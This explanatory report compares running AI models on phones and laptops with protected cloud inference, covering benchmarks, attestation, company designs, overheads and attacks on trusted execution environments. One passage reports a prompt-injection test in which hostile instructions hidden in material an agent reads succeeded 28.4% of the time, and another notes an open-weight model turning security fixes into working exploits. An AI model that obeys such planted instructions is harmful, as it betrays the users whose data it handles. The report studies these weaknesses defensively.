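The largest gap in this table is between phones and laptops. Radovič and colleagues treat the 27-billion-parameter model as a cloud model, but it fits on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. On the same test, it beat the two much larger cloud models they used, which completed 59.5% and 57.1%. Phone-sized models are almost useless at running the whole task, and the 12-billion-parameter model needs more memory than most phones have left after accounting for the context and the operating system.

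Their alternative is to have the cloud model write a program from the user's request without seeing any of her data. The phone then runs the program. Wherever the program has to interpret something personal, it sends one narrow question to a small model on the phone, such as whether a message mentions feeling sick, and accepts only an answer in a fixed form. The cloud receives the request and any error reports, but not the messages. If the program fails, the cloud model rewrites it, up to a limit of five attempts.

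With the 27-billion-weight model writing the programs, this design completed 60.7% of tasks. A separate agent, which also ran cloud-written programs on the device but had no local model to interpret data, completed 45.8%. A 2-billion-weight model did the job as well as a 9-billion-weight one, at 61.3%, so the questions are simple enough for a model that fits on a phone. The design still scored about 20 percentage points lower than letting the 27-billion-weight model read everything, and on harder tasks the gain from the small model shrank to about 5 points. When the design retries a task, the failed attempt may already have sent a message that the next attempt can't take back. Radovič and colleagues found that this barely changed the scores, but it could still matter to the person who received the message.

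Tasks can also be divided more finely, by sending only some steps to the cloud. *Hera* (2026) examined tasks in a simulated household and a simulated online shop that a small model failed and a cloud model completed. Given the same situation at each step, the small model chose the same action as the cloud model 35% of the time in the household and 39% in the shop. The small model can complete many other tasks without help. *Hera* estimates that an ideal router, which could identify in advance the steps that need the cloud, would call it on fewer than a quarter of all steps.

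The newest laptop models are built for agents. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights that fits in 32 GB of memory. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that the model scored 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Qwen3.6 27B scored 60.7%. Less than a year earlier, Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured 28.2% for GPT-OSS-120B on version 2, which is only roughly comparable. Muse Glimmer beat Qwen3.6 on most tests of tool use but did worse at operating a computer through its screen.

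Meta also tested how the three models handle private information. On CIMemories, which tests whether a model discloses stored personal details where they don't belong, Muse Glimmer did so in 26.4% of cases, Gemma 4 31B in 12.1% and Qwen3.6 in 53.4%. On a test that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, the attack succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time. The most capable agent of the three is not the model that disclosed the least, and running it at home doesn't prevent these failures.

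### How far behind the frontier local models are

Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can hide how fast the best models are improving. Another approach is to measure how long it takes a model that people can run themselves to match what the best closed model could do earlier. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that models fitting on one high-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the true delay might be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

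Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated their average delay at three months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By May 2026 it had raised the estimate to four months, or 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of these models are far too large to run at home. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion weights, which would take up 500 GB at 4 bits each. The four-month figure therefore matters mostly for who can offer a good model as a service, and much less for what a phone can do.

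The delay between closed and open-weight models also depends on whether the test questions are public. In 2026, open-weight models matched a score first reached by a closed model roughly 4 to 6 months later on nine benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months later on eight private benchmarks. The most likely explanation is that developers, intentionally or not, train their models on material that resembles the public tests. If so, the delay on ordinary work may be even longer. Other biases lengthen the measured delay, since closed developers had some access to a few of the "private" tests, and testers often run open models through outside hosting firms that may set them up badly.

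Estimates from later in 2026 mostly fall between the public and private figures. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of 6 to 7 months on such tasks in October and about 7 months on a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture. Its latest figure for consumer hardware is still the one from August 2025. The newsletter Interconnects argues that all such comparisons are incomplete, because testers give each model a bare-bones setup instead of the coding tools its developers trained it to use.

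None of these estimates covers phones, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results offer a rough guide. Qwen3-4B, a phone-sized model from 2025, answered 49.6% of their queries, about the same share as the best 2024 local model they tested. On single questions, phones seem to be about a year behind good laptops and perhaps a year and a half to two years behind the frontier. They are probably further behind as agents.

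### A fixed standard or a moving one

People disagree about whether this delay matters. Some argue that each task requires a certain level of competence, and that once small models reach it, further progress in the cloud is irrelevant to that task. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that personal computers replaced mainframes for most work when they became good enough for it, long before they were as powerful. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) applies this argument to personal agents, claiming that small models can already handle scheduling, summarising and calling other software. It concedes that a large gap remains in scientific reasoning, vaguely specified programming and deep factual knowledge. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), from Meta, similarly argues that narrow tasks need reliability, speed and low cost more than broad intelligence.

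The record on fixed tasks supports them. By the study's lenient grading, the share of chat prompts that local models could handle rose from 29% in 2023 to 98% in 2025, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. The AppWorld results also support them when the task is a single question about a single message, but contradict the broader claim about personal agents. *Beyond Scaling* names Qwen3-4B among the competitive small models, yet no model of that size completed more than 5.9% of AppWorld's multi-step tasks.

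The opposing view is that people ask more of an assistant as the best assistants improve. Most of the chat prompts in *Intelligence per Watt* ask for writing or an explanation, which is what people wanted from ChatGPT when they typed them. Someone who has since used a cloud agent to sort out an insurance claim will judge the phone's assistant by that experience. Progress on hard problems is also slower. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sorted reasoning problems by the size of model needed to solve them. On the hardest sixth, local models improved only from 3.3% in 2023 to 4.7% in 2025, though a low score was guaranteed because the team had defined that group as the problems current models couldn't solve.

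For some work, no model is good enough yet. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. For such work, every improvement in cloud models is useful, and a model that is a year behind does it worse.

Much of the dispute can be settled task by task. The woman in the example needs a model that can tell whether a message mentions nausea. A phone can probably do this now, and a better cloud model wouldn't change the answer. Interpreting nine days of raised pulse alongside her messages and medical history is much harder, and the standard may rise as medicine and models improve. The difficulty of spotting a fake message from her clinic depends on the model the fraudster used to write it, and fraudsters can use strong models too. Epoch AI reports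 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 each. A fixed level of competence doesn't stay good enough for a task with an opponent, because a phone model that is two years behind will be reading messages written by a current one.

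## How a cloud server can process data its operator cannot read

When the woman's question is too hard for her phone, a larger model in a data centre can answer it, but the server has to decrypt her messages first. With protected cloud inference, the server decrypts them only where the operator's staff and software can't read them, and it gives the phone evidence of this beforehand.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates and encrypts a running program. Typically, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a shared server) with a key that never leaves the processor. An engineer with full control of the server who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. As evidence of this protection, the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement identifying the software it is running.

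### One request, step by step

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system of this kind built from parts anyone can buy: an Intel processor with TDX protection and an NVIDIA H100 data-centre graphics chip (GPU). Apple and Google use different parts but follow much the same sequence.

The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software can use the chip to sign data with the secret key but can't read the key. This key is the hardware root of trust, and every later check depends on it. Anyone who accepts the signature is therefore relying on Intel or NVIDIA to have built the chip properly and kept its keys safe.

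Next comes measured boot. As the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. The hardware folds each hash into a register:

new register value = hash(old register value, hash of the next component)

Software can add to this register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If the operator hides a logging tool in the operating system, the register's final value changes, and no software that runs afterwards can restore the expected value.

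The protected machine then generates a key pair. The private key stays in encrypted memory, and the public key goes into an attestation request. The processor and the GPU each report their measurements and whether a debugging mode is on. In *OpenPcc*, a service run by Intel checks both reports and signs a single token valid for five minutes.

Before sending anything, the woman's phone checks that Intel's signature is genuine, that the measurements match the published software and that debugging is off. It also checks that the public key belongs to the machine in the report, which contains this value for the purpose:

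hash(verifier's random number, machine's public key)

The phone recomputes the hash from the key it received. Without this step, an attacker between the phone and the server could pass on a genuine report but substitute their own public key, then read everything the phone sent.

The checks show which software is running, but someone still has to decide which results to accept. For example, the *OpenPcc* prototype accepts machines whose security patches Intel reports as out of date.

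The phone and the server now need a shared secret key, which they create without ever sending it. Suppose the server's private number is *a* and its public key is *g*ᵃ, calculated in a number system where working backwards to *a* is infeasible. The phone picks a random number *b* and sends *g*ᵇ. Each side can then compute the same value:

(*g*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*g*ᵇ)ᵃ = *g*ᵃᵇ

Anyone watching the network can see *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ, but can't combine them into *g*ᵃᵇ. The phone derives an encryption key from *g*ᵃᵇ, encrypts the context with it, and sends it. Machines that route the traffic can see where the request is going and roughly how long it is.

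Inside the protected machine, the software derives the same key, decrypts the messages and pulse readings, and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The model then works on readable tokens. The machine encrypts the reply and, before sending it, wipes the decrypted prompt and the key-value cache. Wiping the cache matters because, as *OpenPcc* notes from earlier research, the prompt can be reconstructed from it. The phone keeps the session key until the token expires, so a follow-up question skips most of these steps.

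### How a public log shows what ran

The phone compares the server's measurements with published ones, so everyone must be shown the same published measurements. Otherwise the operator could show researchers a clean release and give one user's phone the measurements of a version that copies her messages. A transparency log guards against this. It is a public list that its keeper can add to but can't secretly edit, and the phone accepts only software that appears on it.

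Such logs are usually trees of hashes. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until a single value remains, called the root. Changing any old entry changes the root. To prove that a release is in a log of a million entries, the keeper supplies about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is roughly a million), and the phone uses them to recompute the root. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries. Anyone who saved an old root can demand that proof, and the keeper can't produce it if it has since removed a release.

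The log can't stop a bad release, but it keeps a permanent record of one, which is useful only if someone checks it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors do this by comparing saved attestations with fingerprints they compute from public source code. If a company publishes only the fingerprints, an auditor can confirm that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.

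Apple also publishes the software itself and has committed to releasing each version within 90 days of its entry in the log, or once a relevant update is available if that comes sooner. For up to three months, phones may therefore send data to software that outsiders know only by its fingerprint.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the best-known system of this kind. Apple began with five requirements, each meant to prevent a particular way data leaks from an ordinary cloud service.

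| Requirement | Attack it is meant to block | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Someone obtains old requests from a log, a disk or leftover memory | The server deletes each request after replying and changes its disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | A machine outside the protected server, such as one that spreads the traffic, decrypts requests and records them | The phone encrypts to the protected server's own key, which the other machines don't have |
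| No privileged runtime access | An engineer, or a criminal with an engineer's password, logs in during an outage and copies data | The server has no remote login, no debugger and no general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker takes over one server and steers a chosen person's requests to it | Requests carry no identity, and only a few servers can decrypt each one |
| Verifiable transparency | The company runs software that differs from what it described | A public log, published software and a phone that refuses anything else |

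Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a single server, so non-targetability aims to keep that server from being useful against any particular person. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. The machine that distributes requests then picks a small set of servers without knowing who sent the request. If the phone encrypts each request so that only 20 of 5,000 servers can read it, a compromised server can read about 0.4% of requests, and the attacker can't choose which.

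Apple still needs to know that a request comes from a legitimate device, and it does so with a blind signature. Apple publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives the original number back (working with remainders after division by *N*). The phone makes up a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m* · *r*ᵉ. Apple signs this by raising it to the power *d*:

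(*m* · *r*ᵉ)ᵈ = *m*ᵈ · *r*

The phone divides by *r* and is left with *m*ᵈ, a valid signature on a token Apple has never seen. When the phone later spends the token, Apple can confirm the signature is its own but can't tell which phone asked for it. Real versions add padding to the token, but the principle is the same.

*OpenPcc* raises the main objection to this design. Apple makes the chips, issues their certificates and runs the servers, so the company vouching for the hardware is the same one users are not supposed to have to trust. Apple's answer is largely procedural. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, several teams cross-check the machines on arrival, and an outside observer watches. Ernst & Young has also reported on the controls described in Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which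 covers the preparation of these servers from May 2025 to April 2026. These measures help, but they are evidence of how carefully people behaved, and attestation was supposed to make that kind of assurance unnecessary.

### Apple's servers at Google

In June 2026 Apple extended the system to data centres it doesn't own. Its AFM 3 Cloud Pro model needed NVIDIA GPUs, and Apple chose to run it on Google Cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that keeps the same five requirements but replaces Apple's own chips with products from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Intel's TDX encrypts the virtual machine's memory. The Confidential Computing mode on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs extends the protection to the chip that runs the model. Google's Titan, a small security chip on the server, checks that the machine started with the right software.

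For every component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires the attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Someone who stole one vendor's signing keys could forge that vendor's part of the evidence, but the phone would still reject the server.

Two valid signatures don't prove that a machine is in a trusted location. An attacker who has a genuine Intel processor can get a genuine report from it and take as long as they like to probe its memory. Apple therefore keeps an append-only ledger, like the software log, of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet. A machine that isn't in the ledger shouldn't receive requests, even if its certificates are valid. The ledger can't rule out tampering with a listed machine.

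Apple also extends attestation beyond the usual boundary of a TEE, to the software outside the virtual machine. Confidential computing normally treats that software as hostile and leaves it out of the attestation. But it shares a processor with the protected program, and it may be able to work out some of the secrets from timing or memory traffic without reading the memory itself. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source version of this outer layer so outsiders can inspect it. Apple alone approves the server software that its phones will accept, wherever the servers are.

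At an industry summit that month, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for judging such systems, summarised in Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 is an ordinary cloud service that relies on policy. Level 1 adds measured boot and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification and protection against targeting, and Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. The scale is useful, but Apple designed it and its own system reaches the top level.

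It is unclear whether the Google Cloud version had all of these protections when the public started using it. In June, Apple said that it would phase in the complete set over the summer preview. It released iOS 27, with Siri AI, on 14 September, but it doesn't seem to have announced that the phase-in was complete. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), which tracks edits to company documents, found that Apple revised its security guide on 7 July and 14 August. The July revision added explanations of the existing principles, and ConductAtlas' entry for it doesn't mention Google Cloud. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reported that a fuller update would come later in the year. The Ernst & Young report can't settle the question because the period it covers ended before the extension began.

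### Google, Meta, Confer and Cohere

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) said its first uses on Pixel phones would be more timely suggestions from the Magic Cue feature and summaries of recordings in more languages. Like Apple's system, it uses an outside relay and anonymous tokens, but it differs in how the phone establishes trust in the model.

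Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the phone connects to a front-end server running inside an AMD processor's trusted execution environment (TEE). That server checks the next machine before passing anything on. The model runs on Google's AI chips (TPUs), on a hardened platform that Google calls comparable to a typical TEE. The phone verifies only the front-end server, and Google's systems verify the rest against reference values that Google holds internally.

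*OpenPcc* is inconsistent about this arrangement. Its comparison table lists Google as separating the operator from the root of trust, but its text describes Google as both. Google's paper fits the text better, because a Google chip anchors the attestation and a Google service issues the secret key that servers must hold before phones will communicate with them.

Google publishes the fingerprints of the server software before it goes into use. At launch it didn't publish the software itself, but it gave outside auditors access. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, assigned ten consultants to the review for a total of 100 person-days and did the technical work between April and September 2025. Google promised to let outsiders inspect more later.

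WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Summarizing unread messages on ordinary servers would have given Meta the text, and Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to avoid this. The phone collects an anonymous credential, connects through another company's relay, checks the server's attestation and sends the messages to a protected virtual machine that uses AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. By September 2026 Meta had extended the system to Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to its assistant, and to its AI glasses.

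Apple, Google and Meta all depend on relay companies to hide who sent each request. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists relay companies and hardware makers among the parties that users still have to trust. If a relay company and the company running the servers combined their records, they might match a user's address to a request by its timing, although they still couldn't read the request.

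Confer, a chat service from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, is smaller and more open than Apple's system. It runs open-weight models and publishes source code that others can compile into exactly the software its servers attest to, which engineers call a reproducible build. Apple publishes its finished software but only part of the source, so outsiders can't do the same with its releases. Researchers can search Apple's machine code for a hidden logging function, but reading source code is much easier, and rebuilding it proves that it matches the attested software. Confer also protects saved chats by encrypting them with keys held on the user's devices.

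Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, offers Model Vault, which runs its models on servers reserved for a single customer. This keeps other customers out, but keeping Cohere out would also require encrypted memory and attestation. A hospital comparing offers should therefore ask to see the attestation report.

| Design | Hardware | Model | Software open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
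| Private Cloud Compute, original | Apple's chips in Apple's data centres | Apple's | Finished software for every release, and some source code |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google's data centres | Apple's, built with Google | Open-source outer layer, with all finished software promised |
| Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, in Google's data centres | Google's Gemini | Fingerprints only at launch |
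| Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, run by Meta | Meta's | Fingerprints, in a log that another company keeps |
| Confer | Commercial chips with TEEs | Open-weight models | Source code that others can rebuild |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies with the strongest models have been slower to offer this. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the feature processes prompts and replies in attested hardware that OpenAI's engineers can't look into. The feature is in alpha for businesses, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. It does not protect someone who types about a possible pregnancy into the ordinary ChatGPT app.

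OpenAI already offered some business customers Zero Data Retention, which *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a promise not to keep prompts or replies after processing them. This removes the log, but the text is still readable in the server's memory while the model works, and customers have to trust OpenAI to delete it. Private Inference is meant to address these gaps.

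Anthropic has published a design rather than a product. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties: the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the company that provides the servers. The data owner wants to hide the prompt from the other two, and the model owner wants to hide the weights, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The same hardware can protect both. The model owner encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a machine whose attestation shows it is running the approved software, much as the woman's phone releases her messages. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper suggests sealing the weights from the start of training, so that even the developer's staff have no direct access to them.

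A system can protect the model's weights without protecting the user, and vice versa. In the paper, letting the data owner check the software is optional. Without that check, the processing may still be confidential, but users have to trust the model owner that it is. Attestation is therefore worth asking about even when a company advertises confidential computing, because the hardware may be there mainly to protect the company's model.

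The paper also covers GPUs and other AI chips that have no TEE of their own. A company can attach these to a protected processor as an extension of that processor's environment, which would let it use older or specialised chips.

In September 2026 Anthropic also announced EFS, a scheme for businesses. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, EFS stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. This changes who holds the stored record, which is separate from who could read the data during inference.

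### What the protection costs in speed

The usual worry about confidential computing is that it slows the model down. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, May 2025) tested this at Stanford on an H100 with protection on and off, and found that the slowdown depended heavily on model size. The surrounding software also matters. The demonstration ran on closed Microsoft Azure software, so it still required trust in Microsoft.

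Several groups have repeated the measurement since. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested H100s and also ran models on Intel processors alone, where the protection reduced throughput by less than 10%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured a rented Google Cloud machine for Mozilla. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but their paired runs differed only in the protection, and they also report unfavorable results.

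| Test | Chip and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 3 billion weights | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 32 billion weights | 0.3% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100, several settings | 4–8% |
| *OpenPcc* | H100, 8 billion weights | 3.8% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues at Mozilla | H100, 7 billion weights | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues at Mozilla | H100, 30 billion weights, 3 billion active | 17.5% |
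| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, 229 billion weights, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 35–39% |

The table divides the drop in speed by the ordinary speed, as the other tests do, so its figures differ from the 17.7% and 21.1% losses in the Mozilla paper, which divides by the slower speed.

The results look contradictory until one sees where the delay comes from. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, because it works on unencrypted numbers inside its own protected boundary. The extra time goes on traffic across that boundary. Asad and Grunseid found that each command the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. So, roughly:

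slowdown ≈ (commands per token × 12 microseconds) ÷ normal time per token

A hundred commands add 1.2 milliseconds. That is a 24% delay if a small model takes 5 milliseconds per step, and 3% if a large one takes 40. This explains Stanford's pattern. It probably also explains why Mozilla's larger model did worse than its smaller one. The larger model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion weights per token, so it finishes each step quickly.

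Sending the GPU fewer commands reduces the slowdown. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%. Models spread over several GPUs also lose performance because the chips encrypt the data they send one another, and this traffic grows with the number of chips. The loss was about 3% on eight B200s, twice that on four. Training, which involves far more of this traffic, lost 10–13%.

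The user may notice a delay before the first reply because of attestation. Biderman and colleagues measured 2 to 6 seconds for this step at the start of each chat. In *OpenPcc* it took about 2 seconds, but the server reuses the signed token for all users until it expires, so a user on a busy service usually doesn't have to wait for it. Averaged over 100 requests, attestation adds about 22 milliseconds to each.

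## How protected servers fail and what they do not hide

A slowdown of a few per cent is acceptable if the protection holds. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company showed that it doesn't hold against someone who can open the server. With equipment costing under $1,000, they extracted secret keys from the protected environments of both Intel and AMD processors. One of the Intel keys let them forge the attestation that a user's phone relies on.

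### Recognising data without decrypting it

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe a device that sits between a server's memory modules and the rest of the machine and records what passes. The processor encrypts this traffic, so the device picks up only scrambled data. But Intel's and AMD's server chips use deterministic encryption, which always gives the same output for the same input:

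scrambled value = encrypt(key, memory address, data)

If a program stores the same number at the same address twice under the same key, the encrypted value is the same both times. An attacker can't decrypt that value but can recognise it, and with some knowledge of the program can work out which number it stands for.

Suppose a program signs documents with a secret key, which it processes four bits at a time. For each group of four bits, it reads one of 16 entries from a table whose contents are public. Anyone who can tell the encrypted entries apart learns four bits of the key from every read. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key in roughly this way by observing one signing operation.

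Intel's older protection for PCs resisted such attacks because its encryption changed slightly with every write. It covered only 512 MB of memory, while the server version covers up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a report for any computer, including one with no protection. The key came from a machine that Intel rated as fully up to date, so the forged reports passed the usual checks.

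The forgery also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not break into a GPU. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, then ran AI workloads without protection while the checks still passed. A GPU's report shows only that a genuine protected GPU exists somewhere, so the user depends on the processor's report to know that this GPU is handling the data.

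Researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips. AMD had added a feature that hides the encrypted memory from other software on the server, but it can't hide the memory from a device attached to the wires between the processor and the memory.

Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner has by default but an outside burglar would lack.

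Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, came out shortly before. Both applied to an older generation of servers, according to Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). WireTap also recorded scrambled values and built a dictionary from them, a method the TEE.fail attack extended to current memory. Battering RAM instead made several memory addresses lead to the same physical location (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026).

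Some attacks don't require opening the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An administrator could probably carry out such an attack remotely.

### The chip makers' reply

Intel responded that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protection. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it plans no fix.

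Both companies had said so before, and it is reasonable for a chip maker to expect a data centre to control physical access to its servers. But many services use this hardware so that customers don't have to trust the operator, who controls that access. The researchers advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

New encryption hardware is unlikely to arrive soon, so developers have turned to checking where a processor is. Every processor has a unique number. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each number, and the user's software checks that the processor in the attestation report has a certificate. A key stolen from a machine that the attacker bought fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have their own versions, but Intel's covers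 only Intel chips, and AMD offers its to registered cloud companies.

Apple says that its system on Google Cloud doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. TEE.fail shows why other safeguards matter. An attacker with a forged Intel report and a borrowed NVIDIA report would have valid signatures from two independent vendors, so detecting the fraud would depend on Apple's ledger of approved machines.

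None of these lists protects against the organisation that keeps them. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Users no longer have to worry about a server kept by a stranger, but they still have to trust the cloud company's physical security.

### Who could still read a request

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. The protection that remains after a failure depends on how many of these roles one company holds.

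| Who wants the data | What stands in the way | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator working remotely | Encrypted memory, and no login to the protected machine | A flaw in the chip's security software or in the service itself |
| A technician in the data centre | Encrypted memory, guards, and in some designs no way to know whose request a server holds | A device on the memory, as in TEE.fail |
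| A government that compels the operator | The server keeps no old requests, and changed software leaves a trace in the log | An order that also covers the relay company, or secret tampering with the hardware |
| The operating company acting as a whole | Public logs and outside inspection | The company owns the machines, employs the guards and usually writes the software |

The protection helps most against a remote administrator, who could read the woman's messages in an ordinary cloud service, and least against the company as a whole. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which introduces an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that confidential computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a chat should run it locally.

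NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute, which Google paid for, reached a similar view of Google in friendlier terms. NCC Group spent 85 person-days on the system and 15 preparing the public report. It listed 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four low and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker overload the service, and the third might reveal through timing which user had sent a request.

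NCC Group concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk to user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google's central management system, Borg Prime, determines which servers count as genuine. Google could make Borg Prime approve an altered server that copies every request. Google's procedures are supposed to prevent any employee from doing this alone.

The consultants consider this power unavoidable because a company that designs the chip can always build in a leak. That is a fair point about hardware, but a company can publish its software for outsiders to check, which Google had not yet done.

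The review also left out the phone apps, where the data starts, and the AMD platform that protects the intermediate servers. A device like the one in TEE.fail attacks that kind of platform. Some of the remaining work also relied on Google's word. For example, the consultants watched over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs and showed that none saved a copy of its memory, but they couldn't confirm that no other program received user data. Google's statement that an outside auditor validated its design against strict privacy guidelines is accurate about the design, but it covers less than a reader might assume.

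### Bugs in software that passes every check

Attestation shows that a server is running the approved software. If that software has a bug, the report is just as valid.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives the clearest examples. The security firm examined Meta's Private Processing before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the phone's checks still passed:

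- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the software. An insider at Meta could have used them to add code that copied every message.
- The measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system which devices are attached. A false table could have given a fake device access to protected memory.
- The server's reports didn't include a fresh random number from the phone. Someone who broke into one server once could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server.

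Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits thinks other services are likely to repeat these mistakes, which seems right, since each involved something the designers hadn't thought to measure.

Outsiders can look for such gaps if a service publishes enough. In November 2026 Miller described how they do this at smaller private inference companies. The auditor first matches the attestation reports to the public source code. The harder step is finding anything the operator could change without altering the report, such as a configuration file or a machine outside the protected boundary. That takes judgement, and auditors often miss things.

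At NEAR AI, one of these companies, the hardware protection worked and the software behind it failed. A firm called teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noticed that the controls of the program serving the model had no password. In September it noted that only one other program, a proxy, kept outsiders away from those controls. Between 6 and 8 November an attacker used a bug to get past the proxy and ran malicious code inside the protected machine. In its reviews, teemoon had missed the proxy bug and had not noticed that one of the controls could run code.

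Phala, whose software toolkit Chuang and colleagues had used in their demonstration, had a different problem. Intruders breached a server running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so its protection wasn't fully in use. The attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The breach came to light after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, then cut it off.

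Venice, which resells access to other companies' protected servers, had a flaw in how it returned answers. The user's app sends a key for encrypting the answer, but the key is in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites. An insider could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including Miller's, missed the flaw. A researcher known as KTibow reported it in November.

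Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, and no provider that pays outsiders to report bugs in it. Google's system had the opposite problem, with paid reviewers but little evidence that the public could check. A user would want both paid review and public evidence. Even then, outsiders would struggle to inspect NVIDIA's part of the protection, because the design is proprietary and NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

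### Metadata, the phone and the reply

Even if the hardware is genuine, the staff are honest and the software has no bugs, someone watching the network can still see the timing and size of the phone's requests, as with an ordinary cloud service. NCC Group found that Google's system doesn't pad messages to a standard size, so the length of the encrypted text reveals the length of the request and the reply. If the woman's phone requests a summary whenever a message arrives, the traffic also reveals when people write to her.

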